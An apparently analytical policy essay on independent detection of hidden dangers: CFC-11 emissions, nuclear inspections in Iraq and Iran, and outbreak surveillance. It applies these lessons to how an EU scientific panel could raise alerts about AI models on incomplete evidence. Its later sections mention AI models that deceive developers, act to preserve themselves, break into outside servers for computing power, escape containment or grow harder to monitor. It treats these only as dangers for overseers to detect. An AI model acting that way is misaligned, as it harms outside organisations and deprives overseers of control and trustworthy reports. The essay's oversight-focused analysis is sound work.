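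The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere never rose, so anyone watching only for a rise would have missed the increase in emissions. Emissions equal the amount that the atmosphere destroys minus the fall in the amount it contains. If the atmosphere destroys 100,000 tonnes a year, for example, a fall of 46,000 tonnes means that emissions were 54,000 tonnes, and a fall of only 33,000 means that they were 67,000. Montzka and colleagues calculated those emissions for 2002–2012 and 2014–2016 respectively, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

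Two other measurements suggested that CFC-11 was declining more slowly because of new emissions, not because the atmosphere was destroying less of it. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half, as it would if factories in the north were releasing more. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, concentrations of other industrial gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. Wind models traced the autumn air carrying extra amounts of these gases to eastern Asia.

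The researchers were more confident that emissions had risen than they were about the size of the increase. Their more detailed simulations suggested that changes in atmospheric circulation could account for up to half of the calculated increase. But the difference between the hemispheres did not grow in any simulation with constant emissions.

They inferred secret production by eliminating other explanations. Old foam could explain the figures only if it was leaking twice as fast as 15 years earlier. If the source were demolition of old buildings, emissions should have risen first in developed countries, which had used most of the gas in the 1970s, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some factories could make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not much, and they would likely capture most of it.

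### From eastern Asia to two provinces

Measurements from Hawaii can't show how much gas each area of Asia emits because, as the chemist Matt Rigby told Eos, "the further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes." He and his colleagues therefore used stations in South Korea and Japan and ran weather models backwards from them. They traced about 7,000 extra tonnes a year to eastern China, particularly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

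Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) give that figure a margin of 4,000 tonnes either way in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*. They estimate that it explains 60% of the global increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points, so eastern China may account for between a fifth of the rise and all of it. The stations also could not identify a factory or even an industry. That evidence came from people in China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and *The New York Times* reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants.

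| Date | Event | Time since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Emissions start to rise | – |
| 2016 | Montzka's team presents the uneven decline at two conferences, as an open question | About 3 years |
| May 2018 | The team publishes its finding | About 5 years |
| November 2018 | The treaty's parties ask for a scientific report | Over 5 years |
| May 2019 | Rigby's team publishes the link to eastern China | About 6 years |
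| 2019 | Emissions return to their 2008–2012 level | About 6 years |
| February 2021 | Two papers report the fall | About 8 years |

Peer review and publication took only six months of the first five years. For much of the rest, the scientists needed more data to tell a real increase from a few years of unusual winds.

CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, between 2018 and 2019. Tougher enforcement is the most likely explanation, but it is unclear how much of it the scientists prompted. China began inspections in late 2018, after the scientists had published their finding. However, production was probably already declining in 2017 and 2018, partly before publication, because emissions in eastern China of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. China's inspectors also found little production compared with what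 the measurements implied.

The extra emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes by 2019, and Chipperfield and colleagues expect them to delay the ozone layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years. Detection after five years was still useful because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but it would have come too late to help contain an outbreak that doubles every four days.

### Regions without a monitoring station

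By 2022 scientists had found the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a report by the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, found that gaps in monitoring were too large to determine whether all of these emissions had stopped. Ideally, a station is less than about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from a source, according to a presentation by the Ozone Secretariat. Much of the world has no station that close.

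The same gap affects HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant. The 2022 assessment put global emissions at up to eight times the expected level. India, Russia and parts of China outside the east also make the refrigerant, but the global network that detects HFC-23 cannot measure their emissions, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Scientists can therefore tell that some reports are wrong but cannot establish whose.

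The treaty's parties began to study these gaps in 2021, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* shows that they were still asking for evaluations of possible sites at their thirty-seventh meeting. Funding is another weakness. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reports that an American campaign group warned the parties about looming cuts at NASA and at NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the two global networks measuring CFC-11. Independent measurement doesn't need the monitored party's cooperation, but it does need funding every year, even when it finds nothing.

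### Three conditions for independent detection

Outsiders can gather evidence without the monitored party's help only if the danger leaves a trace outside the party's premises, someone measures that trace continuously, and the trace identifies its source. CFC-11 fully met the first two conditions and partly met the third.

Continuous measurement is valuable because it shows when a trend changes. Regular measurements of CFC-11 began in the 1970s, so scientists knew how quickly it had been declining before 2013 and could tell when the decline slowed. A station that opened in 2014 would have recorded only a banned gas becoming slightly rarer each year, which would have suggested that the ban was working.

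### Nuclear inspections in Iraq and Iran

A secret nuclear programme usually leaves less evidence off site than a chemical plant that leaks gas. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found none missing. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in uninspected buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre the IAEA had been visiting for years. The earlier checks could be accurate and still miss the programme because they started from Iraq's own list.

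In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which supplements states' inspection agreements. States that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear industry and give inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and to some other places. By then, inspectors had also begun wiping surfaces with cotton cloths to collect microscopic particles. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle shows whether the uranium is enriched, and the particles are very hard to clean away.

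In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there, but they still found enriched uranium. Iran said that highly enriched particles had arrived on equipment bought abroad, and the IAEA later judged that this explanation largely fitted the evidence. The samples showed that Iran's earlier account of the workshop was incomplete, though they could not by themselves show who had enriched the uranium.

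This kind of sampling does not rely on the state's declarations, but the state still has to let inspectors in. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed IAEA cameras in June 2022. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and at the end of that year inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to weapons grade. Satellites could photograph tunnel entrances but not count the containers inside, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the uranium was.

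Renewed access would not fill the gap in the record. Inspectors could count the uranium-enrichment centrifuges that Iran showed them, but they could not rule out others built while the cameras were gone. An AI company's incident logs pose a similar problem. An evaluator who arrives in November can read whatever the company kept from June, but has no independent way to know what it did not record.

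### News, travellers and sewage

Outbreaks leave more traces than centrifuges do, because patients talk, travel and shed pathogens into sewage. The cheapest method is open-source surveillance, in which analysts and software search news sites, social media and specialist mailing lists for signs of disease. This can reveal an outbreak before the government reports it, but still late. On 10 February 2003, ProMED circulated a question about reported deaths in Guangzhou, one day before China reported SARS to WHO but 86 days after the outbreak began. The method also depends on local people being able to publish, as in Wuhan, where the first public signs included leaked hospital notices.

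Testing travellers works even when the press reports nothing, and it can show both that an outbreak exists and how large it is. On 17 January 2020, when the official count of confirmed cases in Wuhan had stood at 41 for days, researchers at Imperial College London estimated the true number from three infected travellers found in Thailand and Japan. Wuhan's airport served a population of about 19 million, and about 3,300 people a day flew abroad from it. The researchers assumed that ten days passed between infection and detection. In that time 33,000 people would fly abroad, so each infected person had about a 1 in 576 chance of being among them. Three cases abroad therefore implied roughly 3 × 576, or about 1,700, cases in Wuhan.

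With only three cases, the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 400 to about 4,500. Even the low end was ten times the official count and hard to explain by contact with animals at one market. If foreign airports had missed some infected travellers, the true number would have been higher still. The estimate needed no data from Chinese hospitals and came three days before Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people.

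Wastewater sampling looks for a pathogen's genetic material, which infected people shed whether or not they see a doctor. In New Haven, Connecticut, researchers measured the coronavirus in sewage sludge in spring 2020. The signal was 0 to 2 days ahead of positive tests when they dated tests by sample collection, and 6 to 8 days ahead when they dated them by official reporting. Most of the advantage therefore came from avoiding reporting delays. The gain can be much larger for a disease with few visible cases. In 2013 Israel found wild poliovirus in its sewage although nobody there had been paralysed.

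Testing sewage for a virus usually requires knowing which genetic sequence to look for, so it would have been of little use in early January 2020, when only a few Chinese laboratories had the SARS-CoV-2 genome. A government also controls its own sewers, but other countries can sample wastewater from arriving aircraft instead.

### Which AI dangers leave evidence outside the company?

Intelligence analysts decide in advance which signs would point to a threat and then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI and proposes seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Some would be much easier for an outsider to see than others. If a model deceives its developers, the evidence stays in their logs, but if it breaks into somebody else's server to get more computing power,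 there may be evidence on that server too.

The warning scale runs from 0 to 5 and rises largely with the number of incidents outside the laboratory. Isolated incidents correspond to level 2, several with a consistent pattern to level 3, and widespread ones to level 4. A panel that learns of only one incident in five could easily set the warning one level too low.

| Outside signal | What it can detect | Does it reach models used only inside a company? |
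|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Abilities and behaviour that any user can bring out | No |
| Reports from harmed organisations | Intrusions that the victim notices | Yes, if the model affects an outsider |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee has seen | Yes |
| Signs of large computing use | The size of a data centre and roughly what it could train | Only that such a model could exist |

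**Tests of released models** are the closest equivalent to an air-monitoring station, because researchers can ask the same questions every week and notice when a company's update changes the answers. If the company has published the model's weights, researchers can also test it on their own computers, where the company cannot watch, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. They have less freedom with a model they can reach only through the company's interface, because the company can recognise testers and close their accounts. Researchers cannot run either kind of test before a model is released.

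**Harmed organisations** can provide evidence about unreleased models, but only if they notice the harm, as Hugging Face did and Services Australia did not. Even then, they may be unable to tell whose model was responsible, because an intruder's traffic can come from rented servers and may not identify the developer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself made its connection public.

A panel can also use victims' reports to estimate how much a company's own monitoring misses, with the same method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a company lists 20 intrusions by its agents, and victims independently report 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company found half of the intrusions that victims reported. If it found half of the others too, the true total is about 40.

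The overlap between a company's list of attacks and a list of attacks reported by victims can be used to estimate the total number of attacks, but only if the two lists are independent. Both the company and the victims are more likely to notice a noisy attack than a quiet one, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The same happens if the company adds attacks it learned about from victims to its own list. A panel would therefore need the company's list as it stood before any victim came forward.

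EU rules already require many important organisations, such as hospitals and energy companies, to report significant cyber incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. These reports go to national cybersecurity authorities, so the AI Office would need an arrangement to see the ones that might involve an AI agent. Security researchers also run decoy servers that record whoever attacks them. Decoys can measure attacks continuously, which real victims can seldom do, but they record only the agents that find them.

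**Whistleblowers** can report things that leave no trace outside the organisation, such as a test result that managers decided to hide. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets them contact the office securely and anonymously. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report infringements of the Act. Under those rules, an employer may not dismiss or demote someone for a protected report. If a dismissed whistleblower goes to court, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal.

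Whistleblower protection has gaps where the panel most needs it. It covers reports of breaches of the law, but experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model in testing. An engineer who sees an agent escape from a test may therefore not know whether a report would be covered, although reasonable grounds for believing that it is covered should be enough.

Many of the engineers who would have something to report work in California, where an EU directive offers little help against an American employer. California's own law on advanced AI, passed in 2025, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. It covers what they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not what they tell a European regulator.

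Secrecy within a company makes it even less likely that an employee will report a danger. If 20 employees know about it and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. If only three know, it is 14%. Even the 64% is optimistic, because it assumes that employees decide independently. A few dismissals can discourage all 20 at once. Former staff linked such dismissals at OpenAI to contact with outside evaluators.

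**Signs of large computing use** include satellite images of data centres, electricity connections, cooling equipment and chip sales. A company can hardly hide a building that uses as much power as a city, so this evidence is available long before a model's release. But it reveals little about what the chips are used for. A data centre with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second in total and could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under six days. From outside, training a model for those six days may look much like answering customers' questions.

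An outside estimate of this sort can show only that a company has the machines to train an unannounced model. To learn whether such a model exists and what it has done, the panel would have to ask the company, hear from someone who works there, or wait until the model affects somebody outside.

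## When should a panel raise an alert on incomplete evidence?

A panel should raise an alert when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the harm it expects to cause. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss that a correct alert would prevent, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. On average an alert prevents a loss of *pL* and causes a cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The first amount exceeds the second when

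*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a correct alert prevents a loss of 19. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. At exactly 5%, 100 alerts would include 5 correct ones, which prevent 95 units of loss, and 95 false alarms, which cause 95 units.

In the earlier example, the chance of danger started at 10% and fell to 7.2%, 4.3% or 0.55% when the monitored party reported nothing, depending on how much that party detects and reports. Only 7.2% is above the threshold for an alert. The chance is 7.2% if the party finds 60% of dangers and hides half of them, and 4.3% if it has the same detection rate but hides nothing. The panel sees the same silence in both cases, so its decision depends on how honest it believes the party to be.

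### Why silence is probably not enough in EU law

Silence lowered the chance of danger in all three cases. The 7.2% chance justifies an alert only because the panel started at 10%, and the panel would have had a stronger case for an alert before the silence. An alert on this basis would amount to a claim that one model in ten is dangerous and that this developer has not shown its own to be safe, and the same claim would apply to every other silent developer.

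The European Commission's text of Article 90 requires an alert to be "duly reasoned" and, unless it concerns a model's classification, to identify a concrete risk. An alert based only on a general rate of danger and the developer's silence would probably fail this test, because neither identifies what the model might do.

Older case law on precaution supports the same conclusion. In 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics from animal feed because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people. Its scientific committee had concluded that one of them, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Two manufacturers, Pfizer and Alpharma, sued. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court ruled that the authorities could act without conclusive evidence and before people fell ill, but not on "mere conjecture". It upheld the bans on both companies'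 products. In Pfizer's case the authorities had relied on three studies that linked virginiamycin in feed to resistance in humans.

A court might accept weaker evidence for an alert than for the bans in those judgments, because an alert doesn't prohibit anything. But the AI Office would need something specific to investigate, and a developer's silence is not specific enough.

The legal test and the formula also measure different things, so a panel has to check both. A documented flaw with a 3% chance of causing serious harm could be concrete enough for Article 90 but fall below a 5% threshold, while a vague worry could exceed the threshold and still fail the legal test.

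### When the alert mainly brings a demand for evidence

The 5% threshold assumes that a false alarm is fairly harmful. If the AI Office responds to an alert by asking for documents, a false alarm uses some staff time and some of the provider's money. If this lowers *F* to 0.1 while *L* stays at 19, the threshold falls to about 0.52%, and even the 0.55% case would justify an alert.

That is too generous, because a demand for documents prevents harm only if the provider answers truthfully and the AI Office acts on the answer in time. If this happens half the time, *L* falls to 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 1%. At a 1% chance of danger, 99 alerts in 100 would also concern harmless models, and a small office that had to process them all might miss the one about a dangerous model.

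The panel also can't choose what follows an alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which brings lasting duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A mistaken designation would burden a provider far more than an unnecessary question. The panel can reduce this risk by recommending in its alert that the AI Office begin by requesting documents, although the office is free to go further.

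A PHEIC has no such mild first step. The declaration reaches every government at once, and some may close their borders whatever WHO advises. Its *F* is therefore much larger, which helps to explain why half the Emergency Committee wanted more evidence in January 2020. But *L* is also larger when a virus is spreading between countries, and the panel needs a high threshold only if *F* is large compared with *L*.

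### Would graded alarms help?

Suppose WHO could also issue a notice asking governments to prepare tests and check travellers. If a mistaken notice causes a loss of 0.1 and a correct one prevents a loss of 5, the notice is worth issuing when the probability that the threat is real is above about 2%. The full alarm, with *F* at 1 and *L* at 19, becomes better than the notice at about 6%.

| Chance of danger | Full alarm only | Notice or full alarm | Demand for evidence (*F* = 0.1, *L* = 9.5) |
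|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | Full alarm | Full alarm | Demand |
| 4.3% | Nothing | Notice | Demand |
| 0.55% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The notice lets the panel act in the 4.3% case, where a panel with only the full alarm would do nothing. It also raises the threshold for the full alarm from 5% to 6%, because the panel has an alternative. A panel that dislikes conflict might keep using the notice well above 6% and delay the full alarm.

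In 2015, WHO's interim review of the response to Ebola in West Africa proposed considering an intermediate alert level. In January 2020, Tedros suggested a "stop-light" system, according to Health Policy Watch's *Independent Panel To Evaluate Global COVID-19 Pandemic Response, Including WHO's Actions*. Lothar Wieler, who chaired a later review of the IHR, told member states that they needed to examine the option (Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies*), but he was unsure that a new level would make countries act earlier (Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies*).

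His doubt is reasonable, because many governments did little after the existing alarm. But part of the problem may be that the alarm is so uninformative. Devex's *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic* reports that an oversight committee found the PHEIC's design "very broad", since it can apply to an outbreak in one country, a region or the whole world. A health minister who hears only that a PHEIC has been declared cannot tell which of these to prepare for.

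WHO can convey more without adding a new alert level. The Director-General sends states the committee's views along with the decision, under the procedure set out by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. The committee could state in those views how likely it thinks wide international spread is and how far its members disagree. At present, outsiders do not know whether the committee holds formal votes or applies consistent criteria, according to research cited in Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*.

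The EU panel has only one kind of alert, but the AI Office can match its response to the evidence. This works like a graded system if the office closely reads the reasons given for each alert. If the office treats every alert as an accusation, panel members will hesitate to vote for one, and the panel will have the same problem as the Emergency Committee.

### The case for alerting early

Waiting can reduce the loss an alert would prevent, which raises the probability of danger needed to justify one. Suppose that a week's delay halves that loss, from 19 to 9.5. The threshold then rises from 5% to 9.5%. A panel that puts the danger at 7.2% should alert today. If it waits a week and learns nothing, an alert will no longer be worthwhile, even though the danger is just as likely as before.

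Waiting makes sense when better evidence is likely to arrive soon and could change the decision. A panel that depends on a monitored party often has little reason to expect this. SAGO, for example, waited years for Chinese records and did not receive them.

In 2021, the Independent Panel found the alert system "too slow—and too meek" and concluded that WHO should have applied the precautionary principle to the early evidence but had not (Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*). It proposed faster publication, access to outbreaks, and a more precautionary approach when WHO advises countries on risk, especially for respiratory infections (Devex's *WHO needs more powers, says independent panel co-chair Helen Clark*). The last proposal is the easiest to carry out because it needs no new data and no state's permission. Respiratory infections are a good place to start because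 they can spread widely before laboratories have confirmed many cases.

WHO has since moved faster. During a Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Director-General declared a PHEIC before convening a formal Emergency Committee. Helen Clark, the Independent Panel's co-chair, praised the decision (Clark, in *Statement by Helen Clark*). This shortcut may not be available when a government denies there is an emergency, because the Director-General then needs the committee's advice. The outbreak had also killed dozens of people by then, so there was much less doubt than there was about Wuhan in early January 2020.

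Precaution needs a limit, because a large enough *L* would justify an alarm about almost anything. If a panel believes a danger could do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small from a system card. The EU court set one limit by excluding conjecture, so someone has to show a scientific reason to expect the harm, however severe it would be.

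### Harm to the party named

The monitored party can bear most of the cost of a false alarm. In September 2001, Iceland found the pesticide dicofol in French apples at 40 times the permitted level, and the European Commission passed the warning to other countries through its rapid alert system for food. The first message named an exporter other than the French company Malagutti-Vezinhet. Two British organisations then warned retailers about Malagutti-Vezinhet's apples, and the company's trade with the United Kingdom stopped. Two of its shipments went back to France, and a third sale fell through.

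The company said that it had never exported apples to Iceland and that later tests had found its fruit within the limit. It sued the Commission for about €705,000. The court dismissed the claim in 2004, finding that the Commission had acted within the limits of the alert system (González Vaqué, 2004, *La sentencia «Malagutti-Vezinhet»*). González Vaqué, who worked for the Commission, warns that a later denial may not repair a food company's reputation.

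The court protected an authority that had passed on a warning quickly and left the company to bear its own losses, but it did not hold that false alarms are harmless. A panel in the same position does not bear the losses its mistakes cause, so it must deliberately count the provider's losses in *F*.

Keeping the EU panel's alerts confidential reduces those losses but makes an alert easier to ignore. *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, called for public transparency about the office's decisions. The Commission could meet much of this demand by publishing how many alerts it receives and closes each year and naming a model only after an investigation.

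### The criticism of WHO after the 2009 pandemic

WHO declared a PHEIC over H1N1 influenza in April 2009 and a pandemic that June. Most patients recovered without treatment, and governments ended up with large stocks of unused vaccine. France, for example, had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

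Critics also questioned whether WHO's advisers were independent. Cohen and Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that experts who helped write WHO's guidance on pandemic influenza had done paid work for drug companies. WHO had kept the names of its Emergency Committee's members secret during the pandemic, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest. In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

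The H1N1 pandemic was real, so the alert was not a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and Dawood and colleagues later estimated 151,700 to 575,400 deaths in the first year. The dispute was mainly about severity. WHO already used a graded, six-phase scale, but it measured how far the virus had spread, not how dangerous it was. Some governments' vaccine contracts took effect automatically at the highest phase. Grades therefore help only if they measure what recipients need to know to make their decisions, and a panel should know which decisions its alert will trigger.

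Five years later WHO was criticized for acting too late. It declared a PHEIC over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, more than four months after laboratories confirmed the outbreak. The earlier criticism over H1N1 may have made officials hesitate, but this is hard to prove, and WHO had other reasons for the delay, including a shortage of money and staff.

### Do people ignore alarms after false ones?

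Most of the research on this question concerns weather, where warnings are frequent enough to compare. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found more tornado deaths in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although residents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate.

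The evidence from hurricanes is more encouraging. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes had threatened the state and then come ashore elsewhere. The earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated the second time. This may be because people can follow a hurricane on television for days and see why officials were worried.

In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They trusted advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms did not improve their decisions. Their decisions did improve when the advice included the probability of frost. A panel may therefore protect its credibility better by including its probability estimate with an alert than by trying to avoid a few more false alarms.

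Professionals can also start ignoring alerts. In a review, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of automatic drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so the clinicians were often right, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss a serious one. The AI Office has to assess every alert from the panel, which offers some protection, but it could still do so carelessly.

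None of these studies measured how regulators respond to expert panels, so the size of the effect on them is a guess, but even a small effect would matter. If each false alarm lowered the chance that the AI Office acts on the next real alert by 5 percentage points, then with *L* at 19, *F* would rise by 0.95 and the threshold would rise from 5% to about 9.3%. A missed danger also damages a panel's credibility, which pushes the threshold back down.

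### When is a refusal evidence of danger?

Refusing a request for particular evidence goes further than not volunteering it. Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference from a refusal, assuming that the withheld evidence would have hurt the party's case. In a 1999 dispute over aircraft subsidies, Canada declined to give a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel details of how a sale had been financed. The WTO's Appellate Body held that WTO panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal, but it let stand the panel's decision not to draw one.

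How much a panel learns from a refusal depends on how often safe parties refuse. Suppose a panel puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and that 60% of developers with a dangerous model would refuse to hand over certain logs, compared with 20% of those with a safe one. A refusal raises the chance of danger to about 14%. If nearly every developer would refuse, because attackers could learn from the logs how to attack the model, the chance stays close to 5%.

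Foreign law can have the same effect, because a government's ban on sharing models abroad covers safe and dangerous ones alike. A company may also decline to answer questions about a test because it does not want to concede that the AI Act applies to testing.

A panel can check these excuses by offering an arrangement that removes the stated problem. If a company fears a leak, evaluators can read the logs on its premises. If it objects to the Act's reach, it can answer while reserving its legal position. Suppose half of the dangerous refusers would reject such an offer, but only a tenth of the safe ones. A second refusal would then raise the chance of danger from 14% to about 44%. A refusal is strong evidence of danger when the party holds the evidence, received a precise question, could have answered safely and turned down the alternatives. Tanzania's refusal of a second Ebola test met most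 of these conditions, though fear of a false positive remained a possible excuse.

Adverse inference can restart the unravelling described by Grossman and Milgrom, because a company with good evidence has more reason to show it if refusal counts against it. But a company can respond by keeping fewer records and then truthfully say it has no logs, so the authority also needs a rule on which records companies must keep. And if a panel assumes the worst after every refusal, a company that had a good reason to refuse once loses nothing more by refusing the next request.

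How companies are treated when they do disclose matters as much. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been treated more harshly for briefing the Commission early than a company that kept quiet, other companies would have seen a reason to keep quiet too.

In both systems, an authority can respond to a refusal without assuming guilt. The Commission can fine the provider or evaluate the model itself. Devex reports that the IHR review committee recommended that WHO share unverified but already public information about a significant risk when a state does not reply. The state would then lose control of the news, and WHO would not have to claim that the rumour is true.

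### Writing the missing evidence into the alert

A panel that alerts on incomplete evidence should make the gaps easy to see. Intelligence Community Directive 203 similarly requires US intelligence analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge, and where appropriate to identify what would raise or lower it.

The questions the EU panel helped write in autumn 2026 would be a good starting point. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The invented entries below show how an alert could record the answers.

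| Asked for | Received | Reason given for the gap | What would change the panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| All containment breaches since January | Six incidents, with no account of the search | None | Less concern if the search covered nearly all runs and found planted examples |
| Full logs of one breach | Refused | Security | Less concern if evaluators read the logs on site and confirm the company's account |
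| Effects on the EU | No answer yet, with two weeks left | Deadline has not passed | More concern if a European organisation reports an intrusion the company did not list |
| Evidence that monitoring still works on the newest model | A summary of test results | Trade secrets | Less concern if outside testers repeat the tests and get similar results |

The third row should not count against the company, because the company still has time to answer. If the panel recorded only "not received", readers could not tell an unfinished reply from a refusal. The panel should also record which documents it never requested, since the company cannot be blamed for withholding them.

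An alert is fairer to the provider if it states in advance what would change the panel's view, because the provider then knows what it can do to clear itself. This also constrains the panel, since members who write that a complete search would reassure them cannot easily dismiss that search later. The alert should give a probability too, even a rough range such as 5% to 10%, so that the AI Office can apply its own estimate of the consequences.

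The panel can put the confidential details in an annex and keep the list of questions in the main text. Since the panel can modify or withdraw an alert after sending it, members can update the table as answers come in.
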